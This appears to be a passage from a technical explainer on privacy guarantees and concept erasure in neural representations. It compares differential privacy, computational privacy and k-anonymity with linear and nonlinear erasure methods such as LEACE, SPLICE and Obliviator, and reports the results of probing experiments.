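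Under ε-differential privacy, the two conclusions differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε), whatever the attacker believed beforehand. (One factor of e^ε comes from the numerator in Bayes' rule and the other from the denominator.) Suppose ε is 0.1 and, without Alice's record, the employer would put the chance that she has AIDS at 10%. With her record included, the employer would put it between 8.2% and 12.2%.

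The worst case is an attacker who knows every record except Alice's. This attacker would learn nothing new about her from a computation that left her out, so any change in belief must come from her record. If the attacker initially considers two possible records equally likely, the probability they assign to the right one can rise from 50% to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.995% when ε is 10. A guarantee with an ε of 10 still covers every attacker, but it gives almost no protection against this one.

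"Every attacker" also means everyone who sees only the outputs. Such an attacker may have unlimited computing power and know anything about the world. Someone who steals the original database, or who learns what noise the algorithm added, falls outside the class.

The guarantee also doesn't stop people from learning things about Alice. The first Cancer Prevention Study, which began in 1952, established the link between smoking and lung cancer. Kifer and colleagues point out that anyone who now sees a millennial chain-smoking can infer a high risk of cancer, and an insurer may charge more because of it. This harms the smoker, but the study cannot have leaked the record of someone who wasn't yet born. Differential privacy is designed to allow conclusions like the one about the smoker, because drawing them is the purpose of most research, and a rule against learning anything about individuals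 would rule out useful statistics.

These conclusions can be uncomfortably personal. If nearly everyone in a large office caught the flu, a colleague can see that from a noisy count for the office and guess that Alice probably had it too.

### What the strength costs

The noise needed for a count is typically about 1.4/ε. With an ε of 0.1, that is an error of about 14 people, which hardly matters in a count of 523 but is much larger than a count of 5. The noise therefore distorts counts for small towns and rare diseases the most.

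If a hospital answered the same question a hundred times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the answers and reduce the typical error from 14 to 1.4. The hospital therefore has to set a total ε, usually called a privacy budget, and divide it among everything it will ever publish. A budget of 1 divided evenly among a hundred counts leaves 0.01 for each, which gives a typical error of about 140. Once the budget is used up, the hospital must either stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee. If the hospital accepts a small δ, it can use a sharper composition rule, under which the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases instead of in proportion to it.

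Even a statistic that seems harmless can reveal someone's data if it is published without noise. For example, someone who knows every salary in a department except one can work out the last from the exact average. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) considers a definition under which publishing an exact average is safe, but only if the attacker has no information about the particular people in the sample.

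The US Census Bureau accepted these costs for its 2020 redistricting data, the first such file it published with a formal privacy guarantee. Many researchers have looked for something cheaper, for instance by protecting typical databases rather than every possible one. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, asked how much any weaker definition could gain, and set four requirements for a reasonable measure of privacy:

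- Reordering the people or relabelling the values in the data does not make privacy worse.
- An algorithm does not count as private if its output lets someone reconstruct nearly the whole dataset.
- The total loss from many releases grows more slowly than their number.
- Using k times as much data can reduce the loss by a factor of about k.

They prove that if an algorithm is private by any measure that meets all four, some differentially private algorithm can do the same statistical work with more data. Under the best composition rule known, a task that needed data from n people would need data from roughly n². The key step of the proof is a composition attack. If an algorithm's output depends too strongly on which people are in the sample, running many relabelled copies and combining their outputs reveals nearly everyone.

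So a weaker definition of this sort cannot allow any statistical task that is impossible under differential privacy. It may still greatly reduce the number of patients a hospital needs for a task, for example from a million to a thousand.

### Attackers with limited computing power

Ordinary differential privacy protects even against someone with an infinitely fast computer. Nobody has one, and Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Differential Privacy*, proposed guarantees that cover only efficient attackers. The simplest of their definitions requires that for every efficient attacker A who answers yes (1) or no (0),

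Pr[A(M(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(M(D′)) = 1] + negl(κ).

Here κ is a security parameter, such as the length of an encryption key. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in κ. The last term is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in κ. The attacker may also start with notes of polynomial length, so the definition allows for background knowledge.

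Without the negligible term, the definition would be equivalent to ordinary differential privacy. The class always includes attackers who only check whether an output equals one particular value, because that check is easy. If the inequality held for each of them with no extra term, adding the inequalities over the values would give the ordinary definition.

The two definitions differ sharply in an extreme case. Suppose a hospital encrypts its entire database with a good modern cipher, publishes the result and destroys the key. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key and read everything, but an efficient attacker would learn nothing, so the release satisfies the computational definition with an ε of zero, though it is useless to researchers. The theorem of Blanc and colleagues does not apply here, because their ban on reconstruction covers attackers with unlimited computing power.

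The guarantee covers only efficient attackers, but it still holds after any further efficient processing. If g is an efficient computation and A is an efficient attacker, then running g followed by A is also an efficient attack, so the definition already covers it. Mironov and colleagues also show that the guarantee holds across repeated releases, with the losses adding up as before.

The protection fails if the cryptography is broken. Protocols of this kind rely on a hardness assumption, a belief that no efficient method exists for solving some mathematical problem. If someone finds such a method later, an attacker who stored the messages today can go back and use it on them. Ordinary differential privacy does not rely on a hardness assumption.

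In return, the assumption can allow much better accuracy when several parties hold the data. Suppose two hospitals each have a list of yes-or-no entries for the same n people and want to know how many entries differ, without showing each other the lists. Mironov and colleagues built a protocol using encryption that lets people add numbers without decrypting them, and its error does not grow with n. A protocol that relies on coin flips like those in the survey has an error of about the square root of n, or about a thousand for a million people. Later work proved that a gap of this kind is unavoidable.

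A single hospital that publishes ordinary statistics gains little from computational privacy. For many tasks with short outputs, researchers have shown that ordinary differential privacy can achieve whatever computational privacy does. In *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023), Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues constructed the first task for a single data holder that is possible under the computational definition and impossible under the ordinary one. The task is to publish a program that recognizes the database and rejects certain databases far from it. Nobody has yet wanted to do this for practical reasons. The result depends on three cryptographic assumptions that Ghazi and colleagues call "strong but plausible".

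### Can the attacker cheaply leave the class?

k-anonymity and computational differential privacy both restrict the attacker, but anybody with a second table could break k-anonymity, while computational differential privacy holds as long as the cryptography does. This difference suggests testing any adversary class by checking whether an attacker in the class always stays in it after taking a further step that requires little effort. If so, the class is closed under that step, and the guarantee still applies. Otherwise, the guarantee may fail as soon as somebody takes the step.

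*Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy* (Chaudhuri, Imola and Machanavajjhala, 2019) defines a version of differential privacy in which attackers may apply only functions from a stated family, such as all linear functions. The paper proves that the guarantee survives processing by a function g if applying g and then any attacker's function always gives another function in the family. Linear processing is therefore safe against linear attackers, because a linear function of a linear function is linear.

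Suppose an algorithm publishes 0 if Alice is healthy, and either +1 or −1, chosen by a coin flip, if she is ill. The average output is zero in both cases, and by one of the measures Chaudhuri and colleagues use, the loss to linear attackers is exactly zero. But anyone who squares the output learns whether she is ill. Linear guardedness, the property that linear concept erasure aims for, can likewise hold even when squaring reveals the concept.

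| Guarantee | Attackers it covers | A cheap next step | Still covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity | Those who know the listed columns and see one table | Look up another hospital's table | No |
| Capacity bounded privacy (linear) | Those who apply linear functions to the output | Square the output | No |
| Computational differential privacy | Those who run efficient algorithms | Run another efficient algorithm | Yes, while the hardness assumption holds |
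| Differential privacy | Anyone who sees only the outputs | Obtain a second private release | Yes, with the two values of ε added |

K-anonymity fails the test even if the attacker has only one table, because Cohen's downcoding attack turns a 3-anonymous table into one that is no longer 3-anonymous.

An adversary class that fails can still be useful if a non-mathematical constraint keeps attackers within it. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest a contract that allows a data user to compute only certain functions. This might work for a university researcher who would lose access by breaking the contract, but it will not work for strangers who download a file.

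Sometimes a failure shows only a flaw in the definition. *Differential Privacy at Risk* (2020) notes that a variant called probabilistic differential privacy can fail after post-processing. This variant lets the ratio exceed e^ε only for outputs whose total probability is at most δ. Suppose e^ε is 2 and δ is 1%. An algorithm outputs *a*, *b* or *c* with probabilities of 1%, 60% and 39% on one database and 0%, 30% and 70% on its neighbour. Only *a* exceeds the allowed ratio, and its probability is within δ, so the algorithm satisfies the definition. Merging *a* and *b* gives a single output with probabilities of 61% and 30%. This output also exceeds the ratio, but its probability is far above δ, so the algorithm no longer satisfies the definition. Yet merging outputs cannot reveal anything more about Alice. The same algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy before and after the merge,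 which is a good reason to prefer that definition.

Applying the test to a representation edit requires knowing what the attacker can access. An attacker with the edited vectors can train a small nonlinear network on them, often within minutes. One with the weights can also fine-tune the model briefly, which takes little compute.

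## Erasing a concept against linear probes

Linear concept erasure is one of the few representation edits with a proven guarantee. The best-known method, LEACE, edits vectors with a single formula, and a short proof shows that no linear probe can then predict the erased concept better than a constant guess. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes, even one that only multiplies two coordinates of the edited vector, so its value depends on who reads the edited vectors and how.

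### Information that a limited attacker can use

In Shannon's information theory, encrypted messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, even though an army that intercepts them learns nothing if it cannot decrypt them. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called V-information that reflects this difference.

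V stands for the predictive family, the set of functions an attacker may use to turn an observation X into a probability for each possible label Z. The measure compares the attacker's best expected log loss with and without the observation:

H_V(Z | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(X)(Z)]

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

Here f(X)(Z) is the probability that f assigns to the true label given X, and H_V(Z) is the lowest loss for an attacker who doesn't see X. If half the people in a dataset are women, H_V(Z) is 1 bit. If the best probe in V always gives the right gender a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.15 bits and the V-information is 0.85 bits. V-information is never negative because V must let an attacker ignore X.

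When V contains every function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For linear regression, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that the regression explains. Xu and colleagues prove that an evaluator can estimate V-information reliably from a limited sample if V is simple enough, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors.

Under the data-processing inequality, no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Z, but computation can increase its V-information about Z. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it makes the message useful to a human reader. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its adversary class already includes every computation, which makes its guarantee immune to post-processing.

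Guardedness means that the V-information is zero. *LEACE* generalizes this definition slightly by replacing log loss with a stated set of losses and requiring that no predictor in V beat the best constant guess on any of them. For linear guardedness, V is the set of linear predictors and the losses are the convex ones. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. Squared error and log loss are convex, but the error rate is not.

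### Equal averages

Belrose and colleagues proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats a constant guess on any convex loss.
- Every class has the same average vector.
- Every component of the vector has zero covariance with every component of the label.

The step from equal averages to guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, which says that replacing a set of predictions with their average never increases a convex loss. Take any linear predictor b + WX, and replace its predictions for all the women with their average, and likewise for all the men. The expected loss stays the same or falls. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's average vector. So

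E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + W·E[X], Z)].

The last step uses the assumption that the class averages are equal. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives the same output for every input, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant one.

If the class averages differ, some linear predictor beats a constant. An attacker can start from the best constant guess and lower the log loss by giving a little weight to the direction from one average to the other. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, extends the result by showing that, for a concept with two values, the weights of every linear predictor that beats a constant point at least partly along the difference between the class averages. Removing that direction is therefore both necessary and sufficient to stop linear predictors from beating a constant.

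The covariance condition follows from a line of algebra. If Z_j is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else, then

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) × (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]),

which is zero exactly when the class average equals the overall average. It is also the more convenient condition, because a computer can calculate covariances in one pass through the data without storing the vectors.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

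Many edits make the averages equal. Setting every vector to zero would do it. LEACE is the linear edit (plus a constant shift) that does it while moving the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

In this formula, μ is the average vector. The matrix W whitens the data by rescaling and rotating the vectors until they vary equally in all directions. P projects the whitened vector onto the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result, which is the part of x that carries linear information about the concept.

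With two classes, the LEACE formula reduces to computing the score that a least-squares probe would give x, then moving x along the difference between the class averages by an amount proportional to that score.

An example in *LEACE* shows why the whitening matters. Let x₁ and the concept z each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ covaries with z. The obvious edit sets x₂ to zero, which changes the vector (x₁, x₂) by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, which hides z just as well but keeps the part of x₂ unrelated to z, so the mean squared distance is only 1.

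On BERT's vectors for the biographies, LEACE reduced linear gender probes to chance accuracy about a hundred times faster than R-LACE, an earlier method that searches for the right projection step by step. A classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee is exact for the data used to fit the edit. On new data, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, errors in the estimated averages can leave some linear dependence, so a probe may score above chance. A fair test therefore needs separate examples for fitting the edit, training the probe and scoring the probe. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* splits its data this way.

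### Four clusters that LEACE leaves alone

The earlier biography example shows how much can remain after perfect linear erasure. Four equally common clusters of vectors sit at (±1, ±1), and the concept is the sign of x₁·x₂, with +1 for women and −1 for men.

| x₁ | x₂ | Concept (x₁·x₂) | Score x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Squared error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 (woman) | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 (man) | −1 | 0 |
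| −1 | +1 | −1 (man) | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 (woman) | −3 | 16 |

Because women and men have the same average vector, LEACE returns the data unchanged. The linear V-information is zero, but the mutual information is 1 bit. Adding the product x₁·x₂ to the vector as a third number raises the linear V-information to 1 bit.

The score in the table is the linear rule from earlier that gets 75% of the cases right. It does not contradict the theorem, because its one error is so large that its mean squared error is 4, compared with 1 for always answering 0. An attacker who trains a probe in the usual way, by minimizing log loss or squared error, ends up at the constant guess and never finds this rule, but an attacker who picks the threshold by hand does find it.

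The gap between loss and accuracy can be far larger. Suppose the vectors have a single component, which is 0 for every man, +1 for 99% of women and −99 for the other 1%. Both groups average 0, so the concept is linearly guarded. But with equal numbers of men and women, a probe that answers "woman" whenever the component is above 0.5 is right 99.5% of the time. Linear guardedness alone therefore puts no useful limit on accuracy, though real data rarely has such extreme outliers.

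Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell also distinguish information from accuracy, using a classifier that always gives the right label a probability just above one half. Its accuracy is perfect, but its log loss is barely better than a coin flip's. This example doesn't quite work for linear classifiers, because an attacker could make the classifier confident by multiplying its weights by a large number. The example with outliers does not have this problem. They define a second kind of guardedness that limits accuracy directly. If no linear rule beats guessing by more than ε on a balanced dataset, then the rates at which any yes-or-no linear classifier outputs "yes" and "no" differ between the two groups by at most 4ε in total.

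This distinction matters for fairness. *LEACE* shows that under linear guardedness, any linear model gives every group the same average score. In the table, women and men both average −1, but an employer who hires everyone with a score above zero would hire half the women and none of the men.

### What a classifier's answers can give away

People outside a company often see only a classifier's answers, not the vectors it reads. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved that guarding the vectors also makes the answers safe in a special case where the classifier has two possible answers, and showed that this can fail when there are more.

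The positive theorem concerns predictors that report one of two fixed probabilities, such as 75% and 25%, depending on the sign of a linear score. If the vectors guard a two-valued concept against this family to within ε, so do the answers of any yes-or-no linear classifier applied to them. An attacker who sees only a yes or a no can accept it, reverse it or ignore it. Each choice gives a predictor in the same family, so an attacker with the vectors could have made the same predictions.

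However, LEACE does not guard against these predictors. In the four clusters, a predictor that assigns 75% probability to the hand-picked rule's answer has a log loss of 0.81 bits, which beats the 1 bit of an even guess. The clusters are therefore guarded in LEACE's sense but not in the theorem's, and a yes-or-no classifier can leak gender, since everyone the rule labels "yes" is a woman.

A classifier with four possible labels can leak the gender completely. For example, it can score the labels with the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) and choose the label with the highest score. For the vector (1, −1) the scores are 0, −2, 0 and 2, so it chooses the fourth label. Each label corresponds to one cluster, so anyone who sees the label can look up the gender in a list of four entries, which a linear model can store. The paper generalizes this to any data that linear boundaries divide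 into regions with one concept value each.

People had overlooked this leak because every score is linear, and linear scores of guarded vectors carry no linear information about the concept. But choosing the label with the highest score is a nonlinear step. If V, the attacker's family of functions, contained every function, the data-processing inequality would rule out the leak, but the inequality does not hold for restricted families. The labels contain no more Shannon information about the concept than the vectors did, but, like a decrypted message, they present it in a form that the linear attacker can use.

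Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell tested this on the BERT biographies after erasing gender with R-LACE. Classifiers trained specifically to leak gender recovered almost all of it with four to eight labels. With only two labels the leak was much smaller, and it was smaller still for ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart. The multiclass result therefore applies to a malicious or unlucky choice of labels rather than to a typical classifier.

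Some evidence suggests that ordinary retraining also brings part of the problem back. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap in how often a 28-profession classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after LEACE, then rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors. This undid about two-thirds of the improvement, even though the linear guarantee still held.

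One possible reason is that the guarantee compares all women with all men, not women and men within a profession. Suppose x₁ in the four clusters encodes profession, +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Among nurses, x₂ is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. Among surgeons, the signs are reversed. The two patterns cancel in the overall averages, but anyone who knows a person's profession can read their gender from x₂ with a linear probe, just as one outside fact about a person can break k-anonymity.

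*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checked for leakage within each task class by training a separate probe on each one. On the biographies, most of the edits it tested still leaked the concept heavily within professions, even though they had passed the overall linear test. A stronger eraser might not help, because *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when the concept and the task are correlated, even vectors that are fully independent of the concept must reveal it to someone who knows the task label, unless the vectors contain no information about the task.

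### What probes recovered from early edits

Researchers had run into the limits of erasure before they had a theory of it. Elazar and Goldberg, whose new attackers beat the adversary from training, used tweets and networks trained to detect sentiment, or to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. The attribute to hide was the author's race, gender or age. (The race labels came from a model that used location and dialect.) The new attackers had the same architecture as the training adversaries, with one hidden layer, and chance was 50%:

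| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

So adversarial training removed between about a sixth and three-fifths of the attacker's advantage, even though it appeared to have removed all of it, judging by the adversary's own score. In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0%, while the new attacker scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in training. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, but no variant eliminated the leak.

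*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from word vectors. Both methods defined a word's bias by its position along a single direction, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Hard-Debiased removed that direction from finished vectors, and GN-GloVe trained new vectors with most of the gender information in one component, which users could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the words with the strongest original bias and tested it on another 4,000, excluding inherently gendered words such as "queen". It correctly identified the original bias of 88.9% of the Hard-Debiased words and 96.5% of the GN-GloVe words, compared with about 98% to 99% for vectors without debiasing.

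An attacker needed few labels. Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups by similarity alone, and the groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of words in the Hard-Debiased embeddings and 85.6% in GN-GloVe. Words like "nurse" had moved away from "she" but were still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

These results do not quite show that nonlinear probes defeat linear erasure, though they are often cited as evidence for it. The "he" minus "she" direction need not match the difference between the two groups' average word vectors, so a linear probe might have worked just as well. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues later removed up to ten similarly chosen directions from GloVe vectors, and linear probes still predicted gender about as well as before. Their own method, R-LACE, provides the cleaner test because removing one direction hid gender from linear probes,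 while two kinds of nonlinear probe still scored above 90%. Newer nonlinear erasers, such as the one in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, are designed to stop nonlinear probes too.

### Erasing at every layer

A concept erased from one layer's output can become linearly detectable again at the next layer. If the first layer's output contains x₁ and x₂ from the four clusters, the next layer can multiply them, and a linear probe on its output will then find the concept. *LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer.

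Edits fitted separately to the original model may fail when applied together, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers. Concept scrubbing instead fits LEACE to the first layer's activations, applies it, runs the edited activations through that layer, fits the next edit to the result, and repeats this for each later layer. In early tests, activations at some layers grew until the computation failed, because LEACE can lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending in some of the projection used by SAL, an older method that never lengthens vectors.

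Guarantees against linear probes at each layer also hold for all the layers combined. If someone joins the edited activations from every layer into one long vector and trains a linear probe on it, the probe still cannot beat a constant guess, because the class averages of the long vector are still equal. A nonlinear attacker, however, may gain a lot from combining layers. In the four clusters, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carries any information about the concept, but together they determine it. The same weakness exposed the patient who had visited two hospitals.

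Belrose and colleagues used concept scrubbing to test how much LLaMA and other language models depend on parts of speech. For the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, compared with 2.66 for guessing from word frequencies alone. Part of this rise came from damage to other information. SAL gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE, but it raised the loss of the smallest LLaMA model to 3.24, while LEACE raised it to only 1.73. Both methods removed the same linear information, so the difference must come from what else they disturbed. LEACE probably disturbs something else too, so its figure may also overstate how much the models depend on parts of speech.

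A related experiment on BERT erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. Erasure did the most damage at layer 11, although previous work had found that linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. A network therefore doesn't always depend on a concept most at the layer where a probe predicts it best.

### Keeping what the task needs

LEACE minimizes how far the vectors move, which is only a proxy for how useful they remain. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLICE, an edit that gives the same linear guarantee and also exactly preserves the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label. This is possible as long as the concept and the task do not covary with the vectors along the same direction.

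The SPLICE paper reports tests on Llama language models that complete sentences about people's jobs. The aim was to stop a model from assuming that a plumber is a "he" while keeping the knowledge that a waitress is a "she". The tests measured how strongly the odds of "he" over "she" depended on stereotypes and on facts, where a value of 1 would mean no dependence. In Llama 3 8B, all the edits reduced the dependence on stereotypes from about 4 to just below 1. LEACE also reduced the dependence on facts from 19.0 to 7.7, while SPLICE reduced it only to 13.4. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE raised the dependence on facts well above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not always preserve behaviour. The method also sometimes fails in middle layers.

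Holstege and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier trained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions whether the vectors it is trained on were edited with SPLICE or LEACE. Both edits delete the same directions and differ only in how they arrange what is left, so an invertible linear map turns one set of vectors into the other. SPLICE therefore helps when the later layers are frozen or their training is regularized. It gives an attacker no more information than LEACE does, because the attacker could compute either output from the other.

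### Do networks store concepts linearly?

The main argument for testing erasure only against linear probes is that networks seem to store many concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which linear probes found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and moving activations along those directions reliably changed the matching behaviour. Networks plausibly store concepts this way because much of their arithmetic is linear and can handle directions easily. If later layers read a concept from a direction, a linear edit removes the information the network uses.

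The strong version, that every feature has its own direction, is "almost certainly false" according to the same review. Features can share directions or spread over curved surfaces. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that refusal and truthfulness take up several dimensions. LEACE needs to remove only one direction for any two-valued label, however many dimensions the concept occupies. The remaining directions may still carry nonlinear information about the concept.

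A linear probe may not be the best way to read a concept that is stored linearly. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by adding up overlapping directions. A linear probe for one feature then picks up interference from the others, which a nonlinear probe can sometimes separate out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that there is a gap between what linear and nonlinear probes can recover.

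A bigger problem is that the argument from linear storage concerns what the network uses, while an attacker can use anything that correlates with the concept. Gender in the GloVe vectors is as good an example of linear storage as any concept, since a linear probe detected it with perfect accuracy until R-LACE removed one direction. Nonlinear probes could still detect it after the removal. Evidence for linear storage therefore somewhat supports claims about what later layers will use, but gives very little support to claims about what a person with the vectors can find out.

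Linear erasure has a stronger case when nobody is trying to recover the concept, as when vectors are only compared with each other. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE on vectors for German and French summaries of Swiss court cases, which had formed two clusters by language. After the edit, the clusters merged and documents were easier to compare by subject. Erasure never reduced performance on the paper's tasks, and it helped most when the unwanted concept dominated the vectors.

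The other argument for the linear class is that larger classes are much harder to guard against. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier nonlinear erasers built around one kernel (a formula that measures how similar two vectors are) did not generalize well to attackers who used another. They conjecture that nobody can feasibly stop a general nonlinear attacker without damaging the rest of the representation, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

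## Erasing a concept against every function of the representation

Several erasure methods aim for more than linear guardedness. They try to make the edited representation statistically independent of the concept, so that no function of the representation helps predict the concept. The best of these methods bring strong nonlinear probes close to chance, but none comes with a proof that its training reaches independence.

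### What independence rules out

Let R be the edited vector and Z the concept. R is independent of Z if, for every set S of vectors and every value z of the concept,

Pr[R ∈ S | Z = z] = Pr[R ∈ S].

For the biographies, this means women's and men's edited vectors have the same distribution, not just the same average. In the earlier example with four clusters at (±1, ±1), where gender is the sign of the product of the two numbers, LEACE changes nothing. But replacing the second number with 0 makes the vectors independent of gender, because the first number is +1 for half the women and half the men.

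This protection survives post-processing for the same reason that differential privacy does. Any result an attacker computes from R corresponds to some set of vectors, and R is equally likely to fall in that set whatever the value of the concept. An attacker who multiplies coordinates or trains a large network on the vectors is therefore still in the adversary class the guarantee covers. Independence also prevents two leaks that linear guardedness allows. No hand-picked threshold can beat guessing, and a classifier that reads only the edited vector cannot reveal the concept through its answers, however many labels it has.

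Independence is weaker than differential privacy in one respect, because it protects only against attackers who have just the vector. An attacker who learns the deleted second number from another source can multiply it by the first to recover the gender.

### One kernel at a time

Researchers tried kernels after adversarial training left information that new attackers could recover. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors by, in effect, computing a list of features for each vector and taking the dot product of the lists. For vectors of two numbers, the kernel (γx·y + α)² corresponds to six features, including the product x₁·x₂. A linear probe on those features can read gender in the four clusters, and a linear edit of the features can hide it.

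In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) framed erasure as a game in which one player removes a direction from the feature space and the other tries to predict the concept from what is left. Because the result is a list of features rather than an ordinary vector, they trained a network to produce ordinary vectors whose features match the edited ones.

They tested the method on the gender associations of GloVe word vectors, which every kernel classifier had predicted with over 99% accuracy before the edit:

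| Attacker's kernel | Accuracy after erasure with the attacker's own kernel | Accuracy after linear erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% |
| Laplace | 75% | 93% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% |
| Equal mix of all kernels | 49% | 49% |

The first three rows show real but incomplete protection. The 49% in the last two rows is not evidence for the kernel method, because those attackers did equally badly after a plain linear edit.

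The protection did not transfer to other attackers. A polynomial attacker with different settings from the eraser's scored 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Mixing all the kernels did not help either. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that a new kernel, or the same kernel with new settings, computes different features, so removing a concept from one set of features may not remove it from another.

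The edit did little damage. With a Gaussian kernel, accuracy at predicting occupations from BERT's vectors fell only from 76.9% to 74.2%. The edit also roughly halved a standard measure of how closely the word vectors associate men's names with science and women's with art, but linear erasure did this just as well.

### A measure that detects any dependence

Later methods try to minimize a quantity that is zero only under independence. The usual choice is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. For n examples, the standard estimate is

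HSIC ≈ (1/n²) × trace(KHLH).

K contains the similarity between every pair of edited vectors, L contains the similarity between every pair of their concept labels, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is high when examples with similar vectors tend to have the same label. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, the exact value of HSIC is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent.

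If L simply records whether two examples share a label, the exact value is

HSIC = Σ_j P(Z = j)² × ‖E[φ(R) | Z = j] − E[φ(R)]‖²,

where φ(R) is the list of features that belongs to the kernel. This resembles the condition for linear guardedness, but with averages of features in place of averages of vectors. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, and their averages can match across groups only if the whole distributions match.

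In the four clusters, the covariance between the vectors and gender is zero, but HSIC is about 0.09 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. At a width of 10, HSIC drops to 0.00005 because the kernel then treats all four clusters as nearly identical. An estimate from a modest sample could easily miss a value that small, so a low HSIC is reassuring only if the kernel's width suits the data.

### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

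Akbari and colleagues argue that kernelized erasure hides a concept only from attackers who are linear in the chosen feature space, and that someone who combines the features nonlinearly can still find it. Their method, Obliviator, minimizes HSIC instead, by repeating two steps:

1. A small neural network (the encoder) transforms the vectors. Its training lowers their HSIC with the concept while keeping their HSIC with the original vectors high. If labels for a task such as predicting occupation are available, it does the same for those.
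2. An eigenvalue problem picks out features of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the information to keep and not at all with the concept. These features become the input to the next round.

The repetition matters because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without the second step, accuracy at predicting gender fell at first but then levelled off above chance.

They erased gender from the biographies and race from two sets of tweets, using dialect as a proxy for race. They tested each edit against ten attackers and scored it by the highest accuracy any of them reached. Three attackers were neural networks with two hidden layers, and seven were support vector machines (SVMs) with a Gaussian kernel, which lets them draw curved boundaries. With the best of five older methods, that accuracy stayed 12 to 14 points above chance on a version of BERT fine-tuned for the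 task, and 8 to 12 points above on ordinary BERT. Obliviator brought it close to chance in every case.

Using two kinds of attacker was important. On vectors from an encoder with four hidden layers and no second step, the neural networks scored at chance while an SVM scored about 80%. After Akbari and colleagues reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions, the networks did about as well as the SVM. The original vectors had contained the information, but the networks had not learned to extract it.

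The last few points of erasure take the longest. On ordinary BERT, without occupation labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance. How much useful information is lost depends heavily on how strongly the concept and the task are correlated. Akbari and colleagues varied this correlation in tweets labelled happy or sad. In the last row below, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English.

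| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | With race accuracy at 65% | With race accuracy at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to a biased estimate of the dependence, but even a perfect estimate would not prevent it. A classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect must label the same share of tweets happy in both groups, although 80% of the tweets in one group and 20% in the other are actually happy. Its sentiment accuracy therefore cannot exceed 70%, whatever method is used to achieve independence.

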